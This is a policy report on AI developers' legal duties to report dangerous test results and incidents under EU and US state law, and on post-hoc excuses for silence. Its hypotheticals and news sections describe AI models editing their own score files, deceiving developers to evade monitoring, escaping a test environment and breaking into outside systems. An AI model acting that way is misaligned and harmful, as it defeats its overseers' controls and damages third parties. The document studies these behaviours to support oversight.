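# Duties to report dangerous AI test results to regulators, and whether later explanations excuse silence

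## What safety tests find and what a duty to report consists of

Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Sometimes the tests find such an ability, and sometimes the model misbehaves during a test. A duty to report is a legal rule that requires the company to tell a public authority what it has found, usually within a set time and under threat of a penalty. Until the mid-2020s, AI developers disclosed test results mostly under voluntary pledges, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written reporting into law. Chemical makers, drug companies, carmakers and holders of personal data have had similar duties for much longer. AI regulators now face a problem that regulators in those fields have long had to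 deal with, which is that some companies stay silent and then, once somebody finds out, explain why they had no need to report.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm. The simplest kind is an exam. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at FAR.AI, used an exam of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test knowledge that would help a person make a chemical weapon, but they are bland enough that models hardly ever refuse to answer. Of the four 2024 models tested, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% of the answers right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%.

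A score of this kind measures what the model knows. A member of the public may not be able to get that knowledge out, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. So the researchers ran a second test. They had GPT-4o turn the exam questions into open-ended requests closer to what a would-be poisoner might type, kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with 10 to 15%, even though one of those three, o1, had done about as well as GPT-4o on the exam.

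Results therefore differ with safeguards off and on (the authors call these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation"), and either figure can mislead on its own. With safeguards off, the test approximates the worst case, in which a thief has copied the model or a user has found a way round the refusals. With safeguards on, it measures what an ordinary user can get today, which is only a lower bound on the harm because people keep inventing new ways round refusals. An official who saw only the post-mitigation figure for o1 would find a model that mostly refuses, and would have no reason to worry about theft.

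The researchers had no access to versions of the models with safeguards off, so they inferred the underlying ability from questions that the models did not refuse. They warn against treating the scores as definitive. Whether a model can be released also depends on the cut-off chosen, and the exam can't show which cut-off is right. If 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if 80% is tolerable, all four models could be released.

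Companies rarely publish both figures. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the developers' own documents and found that OpenAI had compared the two versions of o1 in detail, while Anthropic had reported only on a "low-refusal" version of its models and Google only on the safeguarded one. Meta had published one sentence about its weapons-related testing of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details for either version. The survey covered a handful of companies in early 2025 and is now dated, but it led to a recommendation that still matters: governments should require developers to disclose both sets of results to approved public bodies.

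The abilities under test now go beyond answering chemistry exams. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded review of nine developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

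### Results, misbehaviour and incidents

An evaluation result is what a dangerous-capability evaluation shows about a model, whether or not anything has gone wrong outside the test. For example, if a developer sets a model to break into a mock company network and the model succeeds, that success is an evaluation result even though nobody has been harmed.

Suppose that during the same test the model also edits the file that holds its score, or tries to reach a machine the testers had put off limits. This misbehaviour during a test is evidence of what the model tends to do, as well as what it can do, although the effects stay within the developer's own systems.

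An incident is an event in which a model escapes its developer's control, or in which the model or a failure to secure it affects people or systems. If the machine had belonged to a real hospital, the event would have been an incident.

Legislators treat the three differently. The EU rules deal with evaluation results in model reports and with serious incidents separately, while California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", so much depends on how far that definition covers events during testing. Misbehaviour during a test is the hardest to classify. Testers often try to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer can fairly say that the test has worked when they succeed. But the test log may also be the only warning anyone gets before the model behaves the same way outside the test.

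### The case for reporting

The argument for a duty to report begins with unequal access to information. The developer runs the tests, holds the version with safeguards off and keeps the logs, while officials see what the developer chooses to publish. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, called this an "information deficit" between industry and government, and cited early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address large general-purpose models. They pointed out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products. Without similar access to AI, officials could not judge the risks for themselves.

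Under their proposal, developers would have reported test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and safety incidents, including "near misses" in which no harm occurred. Records at the time were much narrower. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. An official who learned of a new hacking ability before a system's release could call for further tests or safeguards. The authors also expected developers to take more care if outsiders would see the results.

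Kolt and colleagues acknowledged several objections. Reports can leak trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or give evidence to people who want to sue. A legal duty to disclose test results might also deter some developers from testing rigorously, since they would have to report only what they found. Kolt and colleagues suggested sending commercially sensitive material to government alone, protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. These measures would not stop a company from quietly choosing an easy test, so a reporting duty probably needs to be combined with a duty to test.

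### What voluntary disclosure delivered

The 2024 proposal allowed for a voluntary start. Its lead author had done the work at Google, which had already made promises of this kind. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets of pledges, made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the White House, Google committed to publish reports on major new models, covering dangerous-capability evaluations to the extent that disclosing them was responsible. In Seoul, it committed to give its home government even the details that were too sensitive for the public.

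Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. On April 2, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". TIME later recounted that Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the next day that the report was missing because the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback in a limited way. The model card (the document in which Google describes a model and its safety tests) would follow at the production launch. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

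Twenty-two days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which had a brief section on safety. Google put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available, and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, says the "preview" model that arrived with the card was essentially the same as the earlier "experimental" one. Google published details of specific evaluations on April 28, 34 days after the release. A longer report appeared in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

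Google reported significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, the company concluded that the model had not crossed its thresholds for autonomy or for helping attackers. As far as outsiders know, the delay did not conceal a dangerous result, but they could not have known that in early April. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, complained that without a model card there was no way to tell whether Google had run any safety evaluations at all. There was also no outside check to rely on, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, according to TIME.

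In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The parliamentarians also asked the company to define deployment as the point at which the public gets access, which suggests that the pledge had left the definition open to argument. OpenAI had relied on a different gap earlier that year when, Nolan reports, it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

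The companies' own safety policies leave similar room for discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%, though the criteria are demanding for a young industry. Most of the companies hedge important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

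By mid-2026, disclosure varied widely between companies. Using evidence up to June 3, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and each of the other six developers a D+ or worse. The institute states that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful, so even the good grades rest on trust. The institute also advised OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

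### The parts of a reporting duty

A statute has to settle, in several separate parts, what the pledges left open. In the mock network test, for example, a model with its safeguards off has broken into the network, and the developer must work out whether to tell anyone.

A company first needs to know whether it owes the duty. The American state laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and set the threshold at training runs above 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1, saying that the model fell outside the class that called for a report.

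The trigger is the fact or event that creates the duty to report. It might be the test result, an intrusion into somebody's systems, or the release of the model. Google's "experimental" label was in effect an argument about the trigger. The choice of trigger matters most for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before release and with fewer safeguards. If only release triggers the duty, a company can run a dangerous model internally for months without having to report it.

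Materiality is the test of whether a finding is important enough that it must be reported. As with the chemistry exam, where the cut-off could be 60% or 80%, someone has to choose the threshold. A legislature can set it in the statute, a regulator can set it in guidance, or the law can leave it to the developer, in which case the company that must report also decides which findings qualify.

A duty to report also has a knowledge standard, which sets how sure the company must be before the duty applies. Suppose an engineer notices something odd in the logs, and her team confirms the break-in three weeks later. If the law requires proof, the duty begins when the team confirms the break-in. If reasonable belief is enough, the duty may begin in the first week. Some rules also cover what the company should have known, so a developer that never opened the logs can still be in breach.

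The clock is the time allowed for a report and the moment that time starts. People tend to look at the number of days and overlook the starting point. In the example, the regulator would hear later under a deadline of three days from confirmation than under one of fifteen days from the engineer's first suspicion.

The recipient may be a regulator, a specialist agency, other developers or the public. Kolt and colleagues wanted government recipients to be able to keep reports confidential, understand them and act on them impartially, and thought cybersecurity findings might best go to a cybersecurity agency. Confidentiality rules depend on who receives the report, because a full account of how the model got into the network would help attackers as well as officials.

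The law may penalise a company for a late, false or missing report. Even a large penalty does little to deter companies from withholding a report if nobody is likely to discover the omission. Lastly, the law may name permitted excuses or offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting.

### Reasons recorded at the time and reasons offered later

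A developer that decides not to report the break-in will usually have a reason. For example, its engineers may have thought the mock network was too simple for the test to show anything about real networks. If the company writes down its reason when it makes the decision, with the date and the evidence it considered, it has a contemporaneous record. A post-hoc justification is a reason the company first gives after the decision, usually once somebody has discovered that it didn't report the result.

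A company's reason for not reporting a result can be worded identically whether it was recorded at the time or given later. The timing also doesn't settle whether the reason is true, since an honest team may have had a good reason and written nothing down, and a cautious lawyer can put a poor one on file in advance. But a regulator can compare a dated record with what the company knew that day, while for a later explanation it must first find out whether anyone held that view at the time.

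Doshi gave her explanation for the missing Gemini report nine days after the release, when the model was already in public use. On the public evidence, her explanation is a post-hoc justification. A memo from before March 25 recording the same reason would show that the justification was contemporaneous, but would not make the reason any stronger or weaker.

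## The European Union: model reports and serious incidents

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, legally requires some of what Google and others had only pledged to do. Developers of the most capable models must send their safety-test results and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models. They generally send test results when they put a model on the market, but a serious incident can require a report within days.

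Both duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes the EU figure as under review.

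The Act contains little detail on reporting. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In it, the lead drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they warn that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

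Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter, and Meta as having declined. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, but the Act's shorter and vaguer wording is still the law for everyone. The deadlines in days below come from the Code unless stated otherwise.

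### Notification and the model report

Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training has finished, and the developer's first contact with the Commission should come well before release. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it doesn't have to report what the model did in tests.

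If a developer believes its model is harmless despite its size, Article 52 provides for it to submit its arguments with the notification. The Commission rejects arguments that the developer has not substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A developer that disagrees with such a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A reason the company already had but never mentioned would not qualify.

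Test results come later, in a document called the Safety and Security Model Report. The report always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code requires a signatory to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test. The signatory must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to draw out as much ability as possible. Bowen and colleagues had recommended reporting much the same two results.

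The signatory must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Random samples could easily miss the one run in which the model did something alarming, so the signatory must also include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. It can't redact the copy it gives the AI Office unless a national security law requires it.

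A company could still look safe by setting an easy test. Article 55 of the Act addresses this by requiring companies to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The Code adds that testers should be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and that 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. What counts as state of the art is a matter of opinion in a field this young, but a company that ran a weak test would have to describe it to officials who can compare it with other companies' tests.

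The developer still largely decides what is material, since it sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. But it must give the AI Office its safety framework, which contains the tiers, within five business days of approving it, and it must approve the framework at least two weeks before release. In the model report, the developer must then justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

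If the developer in the mock-network example thinks its test was too simple to count, it must make that argument in the model report, next to the result. The AI Office then has a record of the reason, made at the time.

The developer must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. The Code allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the general risk landscape, but it need not include the full test results. Officials may therefore receive those results three weeks after the public gets the model, which is about how long Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

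### Models in internal use

Because the report is tied to placing a model on the market, it is unclear what duties a developer has for a model that only its own staff use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. A company could argue that this exclusion covers most of its work with an unreleased model.

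However, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This supports a reasonable argument that a developer already owes a report if its engineers rely on an unreleased model every day to write the company's software. The developer would probably respond that it is still prototyping.

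Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, even before their report is due. The report must also describe how the company has used the model, including in building or overseeing other models. But these provisions don't clearly oblige a developer to send a dangerous evaluation result to the AI Office while it is still deciding whether to release the model. If the model is internal, the company could keep the result in its files for months. This looks like the largest gap in the EU's arrangements for test results.

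### When a developer must update its report

After release, a signatory must update the model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a change in the model's abilities after further training, access to new tools, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. A serious incident or a "near miss" can also require an update. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

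Misbehaviour during a test would most likely reach the AI Office as a near miss. Suppose a released model, in later testing, tries to reach a hospital's computer and a firewall stops it. Nobody is harmed, so no incident report is due, but the developer may have to update its report on why the model is safe. The same applies to attempts by similar models, so if an unreleased successor made the attempt, the developer could have to update the report on the model already in use.

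A company that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its model report before it releases the change. Other updates "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds for them. The company must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning that it has passed the company's own approval process. A slow approval process therefore postpones the deadline, and an official would have to show that the time taken was unreasonable.

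Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model already assessed. Unless an exception applies, a finding that nobody treated as urgent should appear in an updated report within six months.

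### Serious incidents

For incidents, Article 55 requires developers to keep track of, document and report relevant information "without undue delay". The recipients are the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The article contains no number of days. The phrase leaves a company some time to establish the basic facts, but it would be hard to read it as permission to wait for a finished investigation. The Code replaces the phrase with fixed limits for an initial report:

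| What the model's involvement led to | Latest initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

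The Code allows more time to report a death than a computer breach. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that an attack on a power grid or a stolen model can go on doing damage while officials are unaware of it.

In every row, the time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose a hospital announces on Monday that somebody has copied its patient records, and on Wednesday the developer's engineers find traces of their model in the hospital's network. The five days start on Wednesday. The engineers don't need proof that the model caused the breach, because the Code also covers cases where they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The model's contribution can also be indirect.

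The wording works less well when awareness and suspicion come at different times. The engineers might know on Wednesday that the model had been active in the network, but believe for another ten days that a human intruder did the damage. If they then change their minds, under a literal reading the deadline passed before they had any reason to report. A regulator would probably be lenient if the company could show what its engineers believed during those ten days.

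The incident deadlines do not expressly cover what a company should have known, and a company that never checks its logs may never become aware of an incident. The Code deals with this indirectly by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release, to look through media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. A developer that chose not to look would not miss an incident deadline, but it would breach these other commitments.

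The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and what the developer has done or recommends that the authorities do. The developer fills this in to the best of its knowledge and notes what is missing. It must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which happens once it has taken corrective measures. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses, is due within 60 days of resolution. Since no rule limits how long an incident can remain unresolved, the four-weekly updates may matter more than the final report.

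The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on a different part of the Act that developers must report only serious incidents, as Article 3(49) defines them. As adopted in 2024, that article covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which have their own row in the Code. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two conflict.

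A developer could therefore stay silent about a break-in that exposed no personal data and damaged nothing, and argue that the legal duty did not cover it, even though the Code allows five days to report it. That argument is weaker than it appears, because intruders in a real network usually see somebody's data or leave something for the owner to repair.

Developers that have not signed the Code don't have to follow its timetable. They must show "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act, which the Commission assesses. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing a company's own measures with the Code's, and warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, for example, could set a different limit from the Code's five days for reporting a cyberattack, but it would have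 to persuade the Commission that this still meant "without undue delay". If it took three weeks, the Code's limit would be the most obvious evidence against it.

### Whether a late explanation can help

The Code's reporting deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", but the chapter gives no examples. Neither the Act's reporting provisions nor the Code otherwise lists accepted excuses for a late report. They also don't bar a company from explaining itself afterwards, and the rules on fines give it several opportunities to do so.

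Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A company that says afterwards that its engineers honestly and carefully judged a breach to be minor is in effect denying both intent and negligence. If the Commission accepts this, it has no basis for a fine. If it finds that the engineers were honest but careless, the company was negligent and can be fined, though perhaps less than one that hid the breach.

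The Commission must set a proportionate fine based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account commitments made under a code of practice. A late explanation might persuade officials that the infringement was less grave, but it can't change how long the company failed to report. Before deciding, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The company can therefore offer a later explanation at every stage, though how far to believe it remains an open question.

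Lying would be risky, because Article 101 also provides for fines on companies that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But this helps only if officials can check a company's explanation against other evidence. Code signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years, and must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so they can show them to the AI Office on request. The drafters reasoned that by the time a company notices a serious incident, information about what led up to it may be scattered or overwritten.

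These record-keeping rules are looser than they could be. A signatory doesn't have to keep its record of decisions in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves the company some paperwork, but somebody may then assemble the file knowing what it will be used for. In that case, the dates on the underlying emails and memos would matter more than the file. It is also unclear whether a decision not to report an incident counts as a "key decision" in risk assessment and mitigation. Requiring a dated note of every decision not to report an incident would have removed the doubt.

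Companies gain little by reporting promptly. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm actlegal compares this approach to data-breach notices under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Article 101 contains no safe harbour and no fixed reduction in fines for early reporting, although the Commission could presumably consider prompt reporting when deciding what is proportionate.

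### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

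Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with general documentation and legal representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model too, though a recall would seem disproportionate to a late report. A fine seems the more natural sanction for a company that merely failed to report an incident.

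The AI Office began by sending developers requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other on copyright and training data.

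Accounts also differ on which companies were asked which questions. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language report of 11 October, states that the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Arab48 notes that a request does not prove that a company broke the law.

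The word "simple" may have misled some recipients. Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system (a product built on a model). But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information, so a developer that ignored the letter could be fined.

Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to "get their house in order", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

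In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the two incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

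Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. A developer could argue from the texts that a model under test was still in the research phase, which the Act excludes, or that a break-in that caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49) was not a serious incident. The Commission could answer that a model with systemic risk is already on the market once a company has put it to work internally, and that breaking into someone else's systems is the kind of cyber risk developers are meant to prevent under the Code.

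By early December 2026, no public decision had settled the matter, and no fine for breaking these duties was publicly known. According to Mätzler, the AI Office had opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These may be more useful than another questionnaire when a developer stays silent, because they don't depend on the developer's own account.

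## California, New York and Illinois: critical safety incidents and risk summaries

Three American states also require AI developers to report to government, but the duty to report an incident usually begins only after someone has been hurt. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's duties are binding in 2026.

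According to the law firm ZwillGen, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, that would have required incident reports within 72 hours and yearly outside audits, and SB 53 later left out both the 72-hour deadline and the audits. New York later adopted the deadline, and Illinois adopted both.

New York changed its law before it took effect. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025, which required reports of any "safety incident", meaning a known case of critical harm or one of several other listed events. The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's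 definition instead, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

These laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### Incidents that require harm

The shared definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. One of these three is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make the model work), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. Theft alone is therefore not a critical safety incident, though under the EU's Code of Practice it would call for a report within five days.

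Loss of control of a model also counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The laws don't define "loss of control". A model that escapes its developer and damages computers without injuring anyone falls outside this part of the definition, which matters for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

The definition also includes harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

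- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

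Suppose a model under test breaks into a real hospital's network and shuts down its booking system for a week, costing $20 million but hurting no patients. Under the EU's Code, the developer would probably have to report this within days. Under the state laws, it could argue that nobody was injured and that a $20 million loss is far from a catastrophe. California's attorney general might answer that the harm came from a risk that could have been catastrophic, and that courts must construe SB 53 liberally. The developer's reading seems more natural, since a risk defined by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has hardly materialised if the damage is a fiftieth of that sum.

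### Deception of the developer

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It counts only if the model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In the mock-network test, a model might edit the file that holds its own score. None of the laws defines a deceptive technique, but changing a score so that the testers believe a false result would seem to qualify. Breaking openly through a firewall probably would not, however dangerous it was. The developer must also be the one deceived, so the literal wording would not cover a model that fooled only a customer or an outside laboratory testing it.

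Kodama and Chen describe the exclusion for tests as applying to evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. The mock-network test is designed to elicit hacking, so if the model deceives its testers during the test, the developer may have to report the deception. A developer might reply that its testers were looking for every kind of misbehaviour. A test plan written before the run would be good evidence of what the test was designed to elicit.

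The condition about catastrophic risk gives the developer the most discretion. The laws set no baseline or method for measuring the increase in risk. An edited score file on a toy network may reveal little about the chance of mass casualties, or it may mean that the developer can no longer trust its other test results. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, it has nothing to report. None of the three laws requires it to record its reasons.

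An evaluation result alone never meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model breaks into a mock network as the testers asked, without deceiving anyone, the developer has no incident to report, whatever the result implies about real networks. This is hard to reconcile with the California and New York legislatures' stated reason for incident reports, which was to help government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

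### Deadlines

The laws differ more in their clocks than in their definitions:

| Law | Time allowed | Starting point | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
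| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| All three, for imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Suppose an engineer notices something odd in the logs, her team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief on day 5, and it confirms the incident on day 21. In Illinois, the report would be due by day 8. California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. A company that treats confirmation as the moment of discovery would have until day 36.

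New York's deadline runs from the company's own determination "or" from when it meets the reasonable-belief test. If the earlier date governs, the report is due on day 8, as in Illinois, but if the company may choose, it can wait until day 24. The first reading makes more sense, because the reasonable-belief test would be unnecessary if a company could always wait for its own determination. But the legislature didn't write "whichever occurs earlier" here, as it did in the RAISE Act's section on company registration. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving out the determination.

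The reasonable-belief test also limits the excuses a developer can use later. The test depends on the facts the developer had learned, so the developer can't escape it by saying that nobody on the team drew the obvious conclusion. It does little about a developer that never looked at its logs and so never learned the facts. None of the laws expressly covers what a developer should have known.

The 24-hour rule provides limited early warning because it applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which already involve harm. If a thief has stolen a model and is preparing to use it in an attack, no critical safety incident has yet occurred, so the rule doesn't oblige the developer to warn the police. The rule could apply before anyone has been hurt only if a model deceives its developer.

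A developer's report gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires updates every four weeks and an analysis of the root cause.

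### Test results and quarterly summaries

A large developer must publish a separate transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be an ordinary model card, must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

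SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification, with an exception for access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. If the law had covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the release "experimental" would not by itself have let Google delay the report. Google's best argument would have been that the exception applied, because the company said it wanted feedback. That argument would have been hard to sustain once hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

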